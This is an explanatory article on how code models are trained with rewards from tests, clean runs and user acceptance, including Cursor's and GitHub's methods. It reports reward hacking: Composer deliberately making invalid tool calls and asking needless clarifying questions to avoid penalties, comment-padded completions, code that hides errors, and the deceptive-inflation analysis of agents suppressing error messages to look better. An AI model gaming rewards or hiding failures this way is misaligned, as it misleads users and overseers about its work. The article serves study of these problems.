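# Training signals for code generation: user acceptance, successful execution and verified correctness

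## How a code model is rewarded and what makes code correct

A code model is a language model that writes or edits computer programs. Some code models answer a request with a single function, while others work as agents that open files, run commands and read the output, often over dozens of steps, before they hand in a change. Developers build these models in stages, which the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) follows from pre-training on large amounts of text and code, through supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, to reinforcement learning. In the first two stages, the model learns by imitation. In the last, it writes its own programs, some procedure scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make programs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

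The scores have to come from something measurable, such as whether a user accepted the suggestion, whether the program ran without an error message, or whether it passed a set of tests. Slower and more expensive signals include an expert's approval of the code and a proof checker's confirmation of a mathematical proof about it. All of these signals correlate with correctness to some degree, but the cheaper ones can be very poor indicators of it. A common worry about AI coding tools is therefore that a model rewarded for acceptance and error-free runs may learn to write programs that run but are wrong.

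### The training loop

Reinforcement learning has its own name for the model under training, the policy, because one can treat the model as a rule that gives every possible output a probability. The reward is a number that each output receives. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the goal as finding the model parameters θ that maximise

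J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

where x is a programming task, y is a program that the policy writes for it, R is the reward, and E is the average over tasks and programs. The conventional reward in their account is all or nothing: 1 if the program passes every test for the task, 0 if it fails even one.

A single round of training has four steps, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay it out:

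1. The policy writes several programs for the same task.
2. A rule, or another model, gives each program a reward.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average of the group.
4. It changes the parameters slightly, so that programs above the average become more probable and programs below it less so.

Li and colleagues have the policy write sixteen programs per task. If four pass, the average reward is 0.25. A program's advantage is its reward minus this average, so each passing program gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the program more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses exactly this subtraction. Other versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which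 here gives about +1.73 and −0.58.

A program is a string of tokens, short pieces of text that the model picks one after another. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method that gives every token in an output the same advantage, so the calculation doesn't single out a faulty line. If a program with one bad line earns the reward anyway, the bad line becomes more probable along with the good ones.

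If every program in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Training can also only reinforce programs that the policy already writes occasionally. Rad and colleagues show that in their model of training, a task the policy never solves stays unsolved.

Developers want automatic grading because training requires so many grades. With 64 tasks per update, sixteen programs per task and 768 updates, one of Li and colleagues' fairly small experiments needs almost 800,000. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training on a much larger scale, with 1,568 tasks per step and sixteen attempts at each. That makes about 25,000 attempts per step, averaging more than 100,000 tokens each. Xiaomi's software discards a task's attempts if they all pass or all fail. Reinforcement learning for the larger of the two models cost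 $2.6 million, including 12.7% for grading.

A simpler variant omits the comparison. Developers collect many outputs, discard those that fail the check, and fine-tune the model on the rest as if they were examples of good work. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call this rejection sampling fine-tuning and point out that it wastes data, discarding about 61% of the runs in one public collection of agent runs. Because the model never sees the failures, it can't learn from them what to avoid.

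Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own successful runs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They ran the model ten times on each training task and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 runs whose changes passed the tests. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects, rose from 11% to 20%. Reinforcement learning with ten attempts per task then raised it to 39%. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model and many of the early failures came from badly formatted commands.

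Either way, the check does the teaching. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports a small experiment in which a model learned from 5,000 of its samples at a time. Samples that strong tests had approved raised the chance that at least one of five or ten attempts would succeed. Samples that the same tests had marked as incorrect lowered it. (Even the approved samples slightly lowered the success rate of a single attempt, so filtering is no guarantee of improvement.)

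### Specification, correctness and proxy rewards

A specification states, formally or informally, what a program must do on every allowed input. A program is correct if it meets its specification on all of those inputs, including the ones nobody has tried. The same program can therefore be correct under one specification and incorrect under another.

One exercise in MBPP, a popular set of short Python tasks, is to find the median of three numbers. Several of the model answers shown in *DIVERSED* (2026) sort the numbers and return the middle one, which is correct. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) contains a more general version of the task, for a list of any length, in which the median of an even-length list is the average of the two middle numbers. The list [1, 3, 2, 5] must give 2.5, so code that returns a single item from the list is wrong here.

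Everyday descriptions of tasks often don't say which inputs are allowed, so nobody can settle whether a program is correct. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that tries to prove or refute programs against specifications drawn from their short written descriptions. The system found six counterexamples to programs that the researchers had presumed correct. In all six cases, the program did violate the formal specification, on inputs that the written description had not ruled out. One description asked for 2 to the power n, modulo p, without saying whether p had to be positive or n could be negative.

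Code written by models has the same gap. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reproduces some ordinary bugs from strong code models, in which the code handles the usual case but omits a rule about invalid input. One function, which splits a sum of money among n people, returns an empty list for n = 0, although the rule requires an error.

No one can run a program on every allowed input, so training relies on a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for correctness. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) uses "proxy" more narrowly, for measures such as textual similarity to a reference answer. Test results are also proxies in the broader sense used here, though usually much better ones.

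A proxy for correctness can produce false positives, where wrong code earns the reward, for instance because the tests don't include an input on which it fails. It can also produce false negatives, where correct code doesn't earn the reward, perhaps because the grader doesn't recognise an unusual solution.

### Four programs for one task

Here are four attempts in Python to meet this specification: given a non-empty list of numbers, return the middle value in sorted order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length.

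```python
def median_a(xs):
    items = sorted(xs)
    n = len(items)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return items[n // 2]
    return (items[n // 2 - 1] + items[n // 2]) / 2

def median_b(xs):
    items = sorted(xs)
    return items[len(items) // 2]

def median_c(xs):
    try:
        items = sorted(xs)
        return items[len(itmes) // 2]
    except Exception:
        return 0

def median_d(xs):
    items = sorted(xs)
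    return items[len(itmes) // 2]
```

Program A is correct: it crashes on an empty list, but the task only covers non-empty ones. B always picks a middle item, so it fails on most lists of even length; for [1, 3, 2, 5] it returns 3. C misspells a variable name, catches the resulting error and returns 0 whatever the input. D has the same misspelling but doesn't catch the error, so it crashes.

| Program | Hurried user | Clean run | One test: [3, 1, 2] gives 2 | Fuller check: also [1, 3, 2, 5] gives 2.5 |
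|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | might accept | reward | reward | reward |
| B, wrong for even lengths | might accept | reward | reward | no reward |
| C, always returns 0 | might accept | reward | no reward | no reward |
| D, crashes | likely rejects | no reward | no reward | no reward |

A program runs cleanly if it finishes without a crash or an error message, whatever its output. Requiring a clean run rules out only D. The single test on a three-item list rules out C and D, and testing must include the even-length list to rule out B. An expert who remembers the even-length rule would also reject B. Requiring a formal proof would rule it out too, because the claim that B is correct is false and so has no valid proof.

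If the four programs form one group in the training loop and the reward is a clean run, the average reward is 0.75, so A, B and C each get an advantage of +0.25 and D gets −0.75. Training then makes the correct program, A, and two wrong ones, B and C, more probable by the same amount. With the single test as the reward, A and B get +0.5 while C and D get −0.5. Only the fuller check separates A (+0.75) from the other three (−0.25 each).

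C and D contain the same mistake, but a programmer would much rather have D, because its crash points to the misspelled name. C is a silent failure: it runs cleanly and gives a wrong result without warning. Yet training on the clean-run reward makes C more likely and D less likely. C differs from D in having code that hides the error, so the reward favours that code.

The choice of test inputs matters as much as their number. Program C would pass a test on [−1, 0, 1] because the right answer happens to be 0, and program B would pass a test on [1, 2, 2, 5] because the two middle items are equal. The second list can also produce a false negative. Program A, the only correct program of the four, returns 2.0 for it, and a crude grader that compares printed text with an expected "2" would reject that answer.

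### Two meanings of "execution-based reward"

In research papers, "execution-based reward" usually means a reward for passing tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a reward for code that merely parses and from one for code that satisfies a static checker, a tool that looks for faults without running the program. Critics of coding assistants, including those who argue that the assistants are getting worse, often mean only that the program ran and no error appeared. Program C earns a reward in the critics' sense but not from the single test above.

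Rewarding code for running without errors is different from rewarding it for passing tests, and evidence about one is little help in judging the other. If rewarding clean runs is shown to reward silent failures, test-based training may not have the same problem, and its success doesn't justify rewarding clean runs. Papers don't always separate the two. Masud and colleagues put compilation and tests together under the label "Execution", and Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, uses the phrase for a reward that gives partial credit just for parsing and running. "Clean run" and "test reward" are safer names. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that none of the rewards they studied guarantees correctness beyond the tests used.

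### How much of the rewarded code is correct

Three numbers determine how much of the rewarded code is correct. Let c be the share of correct programs among all those the policy writes. Let n be the false negative rate, the chance that a correct program misses the reward, and f the false positive rate, the chance that a wrong program gets it. Then

share of rewarded code that is correct = c(1 − n) / (c(1 − n) + (1 − c)f)

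The top line counts correct programs that earn the reward. The bottom line also includes wrong programs that earn it. For rewards of 0 or 1, the bottom line equals the average reward, which Rad and colleagues derive in a slightly different form.

If c = 0.4, n = 0.1 and f = 0.3, then 400 out of 1,000 programs are correct, and 360 of those earn the reward. 180 of the 600 wrong programs also earn it, so 360 of the 540 rewarded programs, or two thirds, are correct. The developers see an average reward of 0.54, but they can't tell from that figure that a third of the rewarded programs are wrong.

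The share of rewarded code that is correct depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are. If only one program in ten is correct, the same grader rewards 90 correct programs and 270 wrong ones out of 1,000, so three quarters of the rewarded code is wrong. False positives contaminate the rewarded code more than false negatives do. In the original example, cutting the false positive rate f from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the correct share from 67% to 86%, while eliminating false negatives raises it only to 69%. The rewarded code contains a larger share of correct programs than the unfiltered code whenever correct programs earn the reward more often than wrong ones (1 − n > f, where n is the false negative rate). These calculations describe a single batch. Training then changes c, the share of all programs that are correct, and the effect of grading errors over a whole run is harder to determine.

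A real grader's f varies from task to task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on MBPP exercises, rewarding programs that passed the original tests, about three per exercise. Zhang then checked the rewarded programs against a larger suite of about 105 tests per exercise. An audit before training had flagged the exercises on which sampled programs passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. On the flagged exercises, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the others.

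Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger suite and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the other failures had different causes, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the task didn't allow. Estimating f therefore requires a stricter grader that also produces false negatives.

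## User acceptance as a reward

For much of the code a coding assistant writes, user acceptance is the strictest signal available. Half a line in an unfinished file usually can't run, and nobody has written tests for it. But the company behind the assistant can see whether the user accepts the suggestion, which means taking it into the file by pressing Tab, or rejects it by continuing to type. This signal comes within seconds and takes almost no effort to record.

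### From a keystroke to a number

Cursor is a code editor built around AI models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product had become Grok Build by the end of November. Cursor's accounts of its training use the old name.

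Cursor's Tab model tries to predict the user's next edit whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor. In September 2025, when Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trained it on users' reactions. They wanted better suggestions and fewer unwanted ones. Sometimes nothing in the code shows what the user will do next, and then Tab should suggest nothing.

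One way to avoid showing suggestions that users are likely to reject is to filter the model's output without changing the model. Jackson and colleagues cite Parth Thakkar's 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, calculated a score from eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. They guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Cursor instead used the reward to train the model itself to decide when to make a suggestion.

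Suppose, to use their example, that a suggestion should appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t and −t. Cursor's production reward is more complicated, because it also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

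Correctness affects the expected reward only through p. A wrong suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 on average. A correct one with a 20% chance, perhaps because it calls a library function the user doesn't know, earns 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, which is worse than showing nothing. Training on this reward makes the wrong suggestion more likely and the correct one less likely.

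The 60% and 20% are invented, and such pairs may be rare. Many mistakes are easy to see, so users probably accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones overall. Jackson and colleagues don't report the two acceptance rates, so we can't work out from their account how much of the accepted code is correct.

The reward changes the model through a slightly different calculation from the group comparison in the previous section. An editor shows one suggestion and gets one reaction, so there is no group of programs to compare. Cursor uses the policy gradient, which in its basic form is

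∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or silence), π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to that action, and R is the reward. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters θ to make the action more probable. This term is multiplied by the reward, so with the example rewards, an acceptance has three times the weight of a rejection. Silence earns 0 and so has no direct effect on the parameters, but it becomes more probable as rejections make suggestions less probable.

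The formula averages over actions that the current model takes, so after every update Cursor has to give users the new version and collect fresh reactions. In 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes on the same amount of traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Most of the improvement would then come from not showing suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps programmers concentrate, but it doesn't show that the code they accepted was any better.

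Silence alone can raise an acceptance rate a long way. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, took Copilot records from 535 programmers at Microsoft and trained a predictor of acceptance to decide which suggestions to hide. In their test data, users had accepted 22.5% of the suggestions. One setting of the filter would have hidden 52.9% of all suggestions, and users had rejected 91.3% of those. Out of 1,000 suggestions with 225 acceptances, it would have hidden 529, including 46 that users had accepted. That leaves 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions, or 38%, although the model that wrote the code is exactly the same. (Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, and expect it to be an overestimate. Their formula subtracts too few of the hidden acceptances.)

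RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method. A modified editor plug-in records an acceptance if the user presses Tab within ten seconds and a rejection otherwise, so a correct suggestion counts as rejected if the user takes longer than that to study it. The RLinf team didn't have enough real users to train on, so they had a language model rate the completions from 0 to 10 instead. The average score of a small code model rose from 4.532 to 6.897, slightly above that of a much larger model from the same family. The experiment shows that the training software works and that a code model can learn to score higher with a language-model judge, but it provides no evidence about human acceptance.

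### Training an agent on its users

Cursor trains Composer, its agent for longer jobs, mainly in simulated coding environments. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) described how the company had begun to train it on real sessions too, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent.

Cursor records what users do after Composer responds and converts those reactions into rewards. Each round uses billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Cursor then updates the model's parameters and tests the new version on benchmarks to catch any serious deterioration before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy even when all the data come from the current model, so each update needs a large batch.

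Jackson and colleagues tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which different users get different versions at the same time. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. They don't give the underlying rates or say how long an edit had to persist. Both measures of user behaviour are more informative than a press of the Tab key, because they reflect what happened after the user saw the edit. But a mistake affects them only if somebody notices it. At the time, Composer was getting most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug found the following week would have come too late to count.

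Cursor also found two forms of reward hacking, in which Composer had learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate. A failed attempt with valid calls received a negative reward, which made it less likely to recur, but an attempt with an invalid call was discarded and received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

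In the other exploit, Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited anything. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

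Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by making no suggestion, as Cursor intended. A user who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug needs it fixed, so a model that can avoid a penalty by doing nothing is a much bigger problem there.

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any flaw in how the software collects reactions and converts them into rewards, but they argue that such hacking is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats a simulated grader gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. In their view, each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report, and if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

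This argument is good for failures that users can see, since someone who asks for an edit and gets a pointless question is likely to complain or give up. It is much weaker for silent failures, because the user has no reason to object. Approving wrong code gives the same reward as approving correct code, and experiments show that people do approve wrong code. The "if" in the argument is also a large assumption, because users also want code that still works next month, and a reaction within the hour can't capture that.

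### Copilot's move from acceptance to retention

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025), the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

Suppose that each line of a suggestion has a 90% chance of being what the user wants, independently of the others, and that users accept a suggestion only if every line is right. They will accept a single line 90% of the time but a seven-line function only 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). Under the example reward for Tab, the single line earns 0.65 on average and the whole function 0.23. A model could earn more by offering the function one line at a time, though the code would be no more correct and the user would have to press Tab seven times.

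Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias by training a model on Copilot records to predict acceptance, then applying it to correct solutions for 164 short Python problems. For each problem, the model ranked candidates of every length, from the solution's first token to the complete solution. An ideal ranking would put the complete solution first. When the code on screen already included at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked candidate for more than 60 problems was no longer than a fifth of the remaining code, and for at least 40 it was a single token. With only the task description on screen, the lengths of the top-ranked candidates were spread almost evenly. The researchers point out that their model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot showed, which may themselves have been short. They also warn that acceptance rate, like any measure, stops being a good one when it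 becomes a target.

GitHub responded by also optimising for accepted-and-retained characters, among other measures. This measure counts the characters in accepted code that are still in place after a set time. It therefore excludes code that a user accepts, tries out and deletes, and it gives longer suggestions more weight. GitHub reports that its new completion model delivered 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

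Rewarding the number of characters users keep creates an incentive to write longer completions. If users keep a 30-character line 90% of the time and a 300-character block 40% of the time, the line yields 27 retained characters on average and the block yields 120. Adding a comment to the block increases the count further, and because comments don't affect how a program runs, they can't introduce a bug that would make the user delete it. One of GitHub's early attempts at reinforcement learning produced overlong completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and says it added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. It hasn't published the formula for that early reward, so it is only a guess that the reward counted retained characters.

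Retention removes some false positives, namely code that a user accepts but soon finds to be wrong. It doesn't remove the ones that nobody notices. The median function in the previous section that ignores the rule for lists of even length would count as retained until someone spotted a bad result and removed it. Correct code can also fail the retention test, for instance if the programmer changes the design an hour later and deletes it.

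Before a release, GitHub checks whether code works by having candidate models complete code in real repositories and measuring how often the result builds and passes the tests. Its reinforcement learning rewards code for being valid and compiling, fitting the context, and saving the user effort. But the improvements GitHub announced for the new model are in acceptance, retention and speed, none of which measures correctness.

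GitHub keeps user acceptance out of the reward for another Copilot feature, next edit suggestions, which does much the same job as Cursor Tab. During training, a large reasoning model grades each suggested edit against written criteria. GitHub then tests promising versions on a small share of real requests and compares how often people accept or hide the suggestions. It tested nearly thirty candidates over one summer without finding a good enough replacement, then in November released a version that showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate and a 25.6% lower hide rate. Choosing the best of thirty models by acceptance still optimises for it, but far more weakly than using every acceptance to adjust the model.

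### What acceptance predicts

Acceptance gives some indication of how useful people find an assistant. The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, which compares Copilot users' answers to a survey in early 2022 with records of what they did in their editors. The researchers analysed 2,631 responses, matched 2,047 of them to usage data, and combined the answers to twelve statements about productivity into one score. Acceptance rate predicted this score better than any other measure of usage, but the correlation was a modest 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score between users.

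The researchers had expected retention to correlate better with perceived productivity than acceptance did. They checked whether accepted code was still there, unchanged or nearly so, after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes, and all of these measures correlated less well than acceptance. The survey measured how productive people felt, and nobody checked whether their code was correct, so this result doesn't show that retention is a worse guide to correctness.

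Their explanation for the result is that a suggestion can be useful as a template to edit even if it is wrong, while a correct but obvious line saves only a few keystrokes. Some users therefore press Tab on code they know they will have to fix. A system that turns each press into a reward can't distinguish this from approval of the code.

Acceptance also varies for reasons unrelated to the code. Among American users in the same study, the rate was 21.2% in working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends, although the model didn't change in that period. Mozannar and colleagues used a smaller set of sessions in which 21 programmers had afterwards labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised a model's accuracy in predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. Ordinary usage records don't contain this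 information, so a training system can't correct for it.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger role for the person and the project. The study covered about 66,000 suggestions to 113 developers on twelve projects at a large technology company. Suggestions were more likely to be accepted when the developer and project had accepted a lot before, and when they came after longer gaps between suggestions. The suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference.

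Jiang and colleagues then built a model that predicts, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. It was right 97.3% of the time on the original mix of suggestions and 92.2% of the time on a balanced set. Eleven of its twelve inputs are averages or totals from the recent history of the developer or project, and the other is the editor version, so none of them describes the suggestion itself.

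In Mozannar and colleagues' data, the suggestion clearly affected whether developers accepted it. Their predictor scored about 0.80 with information about the suggestion and 0.63 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jiang and colleagues' results don't rule out such an effect, because they measured suggestions only crudely, didn't assess whether they were correct, and used the editor version as a rough stand-in for the model version. They also stress that their records don't capture the most important factor, how well the code matches what the developer intends. The two studies agree that a single acceptance reflects the user's habits and situation as well as the code, which makes it a noisy label even for usefulness.

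### Who trains on user sessions

Companies want these records because finished code leaves out most of what happens in an editor. GitHub first tried to train its next-edit model on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code project. The model tended to avoid editing unfinished code and often did nothing. Pull requests don't record the order in which someone made the edits, and they contain almost no examples of when to leave the code alone. GitHub got better results from recordings of internal volunteers editing code.

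Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on sessions from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. The data can include accepted or modified suggestions, the code around the cursor, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) also allows Microsoft and other affiliates to train on the data, but exempts the Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, though it may use the snippets that Copilot processes while a user works in one. The company had already trained on sessions from Microsoft employees, and it cites higher acceptance rates in several programming languages as evidence that this worked.

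According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customer data when Privacy Mode is on, but may use prompts, code and editor actions to train its models when it is off. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, recorded the same wording on 9 September 2026. Cursor's separate Privacy Policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 5 May, is narrower, allowing training on inputs and suggestions if the user has explicitly agreed or has reported them to Cursor, or if a security review has flagged them.

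Cursor later confirmed that it keeps such records when it disclosed a theft. *An update on our recent security incident* (13 November 2026) reports that an attacker copied records of coding agents' work from storage Cursor shared with a vendor, Fireworks. The records were mostly from 2025 and came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to use them for training.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may use data from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, to improve its models if the user allows it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. Separate terms apply to its commercial products. Wall (2026) quotes terms from OpenAI and Google that make a similar distinction in *The great personal data training pipeline*, a blog post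 from a software vendor. OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT content but by default does not train on business customers' content. Outside Europe, Google trains on what it receives through the free version of its developer service but not the paid one.

A company with permission to train on user sessions may not reward acceptance. It could instead have its model imitate the code that users kept, or turn their requests into practice tasks with tests. Cursor has documented rewards based on user reactions for Tab and Composer. GitHub has acknowledged optimising the original Copilot for acceptance, but hasn't explained how, or what part acceptance plays in its use of customer sessions since April. Cursor has disclosed that Grok 4.5, a model it trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit and released in July 2026, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions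 with agents. Neither Cursor in that statement nor Anthropic in its policy identifies acceptance as a reward, so the idea that it was used as one for Grok 4.5 or Claude Code is still a guess.

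## When approved code is wrong

People miss some mistakes, so rewarding approval also rewards some wrong code from the start. Training could make this worse by removing the mistakes people notice while leaving, or even adding, mistakes they don't. The false positive rate would then rise, and approval would increase more than code quality.

### Rewarding what looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers use its predictions as the reward. Earlier analyses assumed that the person sees everything that happened. Lang and colleagues assume that the person sees only part of it, guesses the rest, and tends to prefer the output with the higher expected value given that guess. They prove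 that, with enough data, training selects whatever behaviour looks best to the person.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The reviewer sees only a log of messages. The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can add `2>/dev/null` to its command to discard any error messages. If it hides a failure this way, it loses a further r points, because the reviewer would rather know about the failure.

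Suppose that r = 1 and the CUDA installation has a 50% chance of working. Suppose also that a reviewer who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks the agent is as likely to have hidden a failure as to have never tried the installation.

| What happened after the drivers were installed | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | success | 11 | 11 |
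| CUDA failed, error shown | error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent didn't try CUDA | nothing | 1 | −2 |

The last two outcomes leave the same log, so the reviewer scores both at −2, the average of −5 and 1. With normal logging, an attempt at CUDA is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 points, and the reviewer values it correctly. With errors hidden, it is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but the reviewer values it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. The reviewer's feedback therefore trains the agent to hide its errors, which the reviewer doesn't want.

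A suspicious enough reviewer would prevent this. If s is the probability that the reviewer assigns to a hidden failure, a log that doesn't mention CUDA appears to be worth 1 − s(5 + r), while a visible failure appears to be worth −4. Hiding errors therefore scores higher whenever s is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% for r = 1. Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on a simulated reviewer's choices, and the learned behaviour switched at exactly this threshold.

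This is called deceptive inflation. For each run of the agent, the overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the reviewer. The definition doesn't require the model to intend to deceive. Programs C and D from the first section differ in much the same way, since C hides its error while D crashes where the user can see it.

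A reviewer can be too suspicious. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of working and the reviewer is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the reviewer values stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Attempting the installation openly is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the reviewer values it correctly. Training then favours an attempt that will probably fail, because it shows that the agent isn't hiding anything.

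Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for when a policy has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value than the reference policy. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent value, or zero if it doesn't. An everyday example would be a coding agent that fills its reply with test logs nobody wanted.

Sometimes no level of trust from the reviewer leads the agent to behave correctly. In another example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the reviewer dislikes. With an even chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the best choice is to install NumPy without it. But the agent learns to skip NumPy and be credited with installing it if the reviewer thinks a log with no message has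 more than a 30% chance of meaning success, and to produce the long log if the reviewer thinks the chance is lower.

The central theorem covers settings where a given state of the system always produces the same observation. If one policy looks best to the reviewer but isn't, and the policy that is best doesn't look best, then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second.

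The theorem does not show how often this happens in practice, and it assumes an idealised reviewer. A perfectly rational reviewer who knew exactly how the agent behaved would not be fooled. If the agent always hid its failures and the reviewer knew this, the reviewer would rate a log without CUDA at −5, below the −4 for a visible failure. Users rarely know an agent that well, and they have little time to learn how it behaves when a company updates it several times a day, as Cursor's five-hour training cycle allows.

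Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for what the reviewer can't see, using a learning procedure given the reviewer's exact beliefs. This produced the best behaviour in three of their four test cases. It failed in the even-odds CUDA case, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed errors. The procedure therefore can't infer from the reviewer's choices that a successful installation is worth the same either way, and it may wrongly learn to prefer error suppression.

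### An experiment with student programmers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the problem's tests. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter code model on correct solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

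The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated human judgement with an automatic reward. In a pilot study, their evaluators often judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, defined as the two that the most programs from the starting model passed.

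Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from before and after this training on 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They didn't know which model had written it, and no one saw the same problem twice. A fully confident judgement earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong, so the students had good reason to look carefully.

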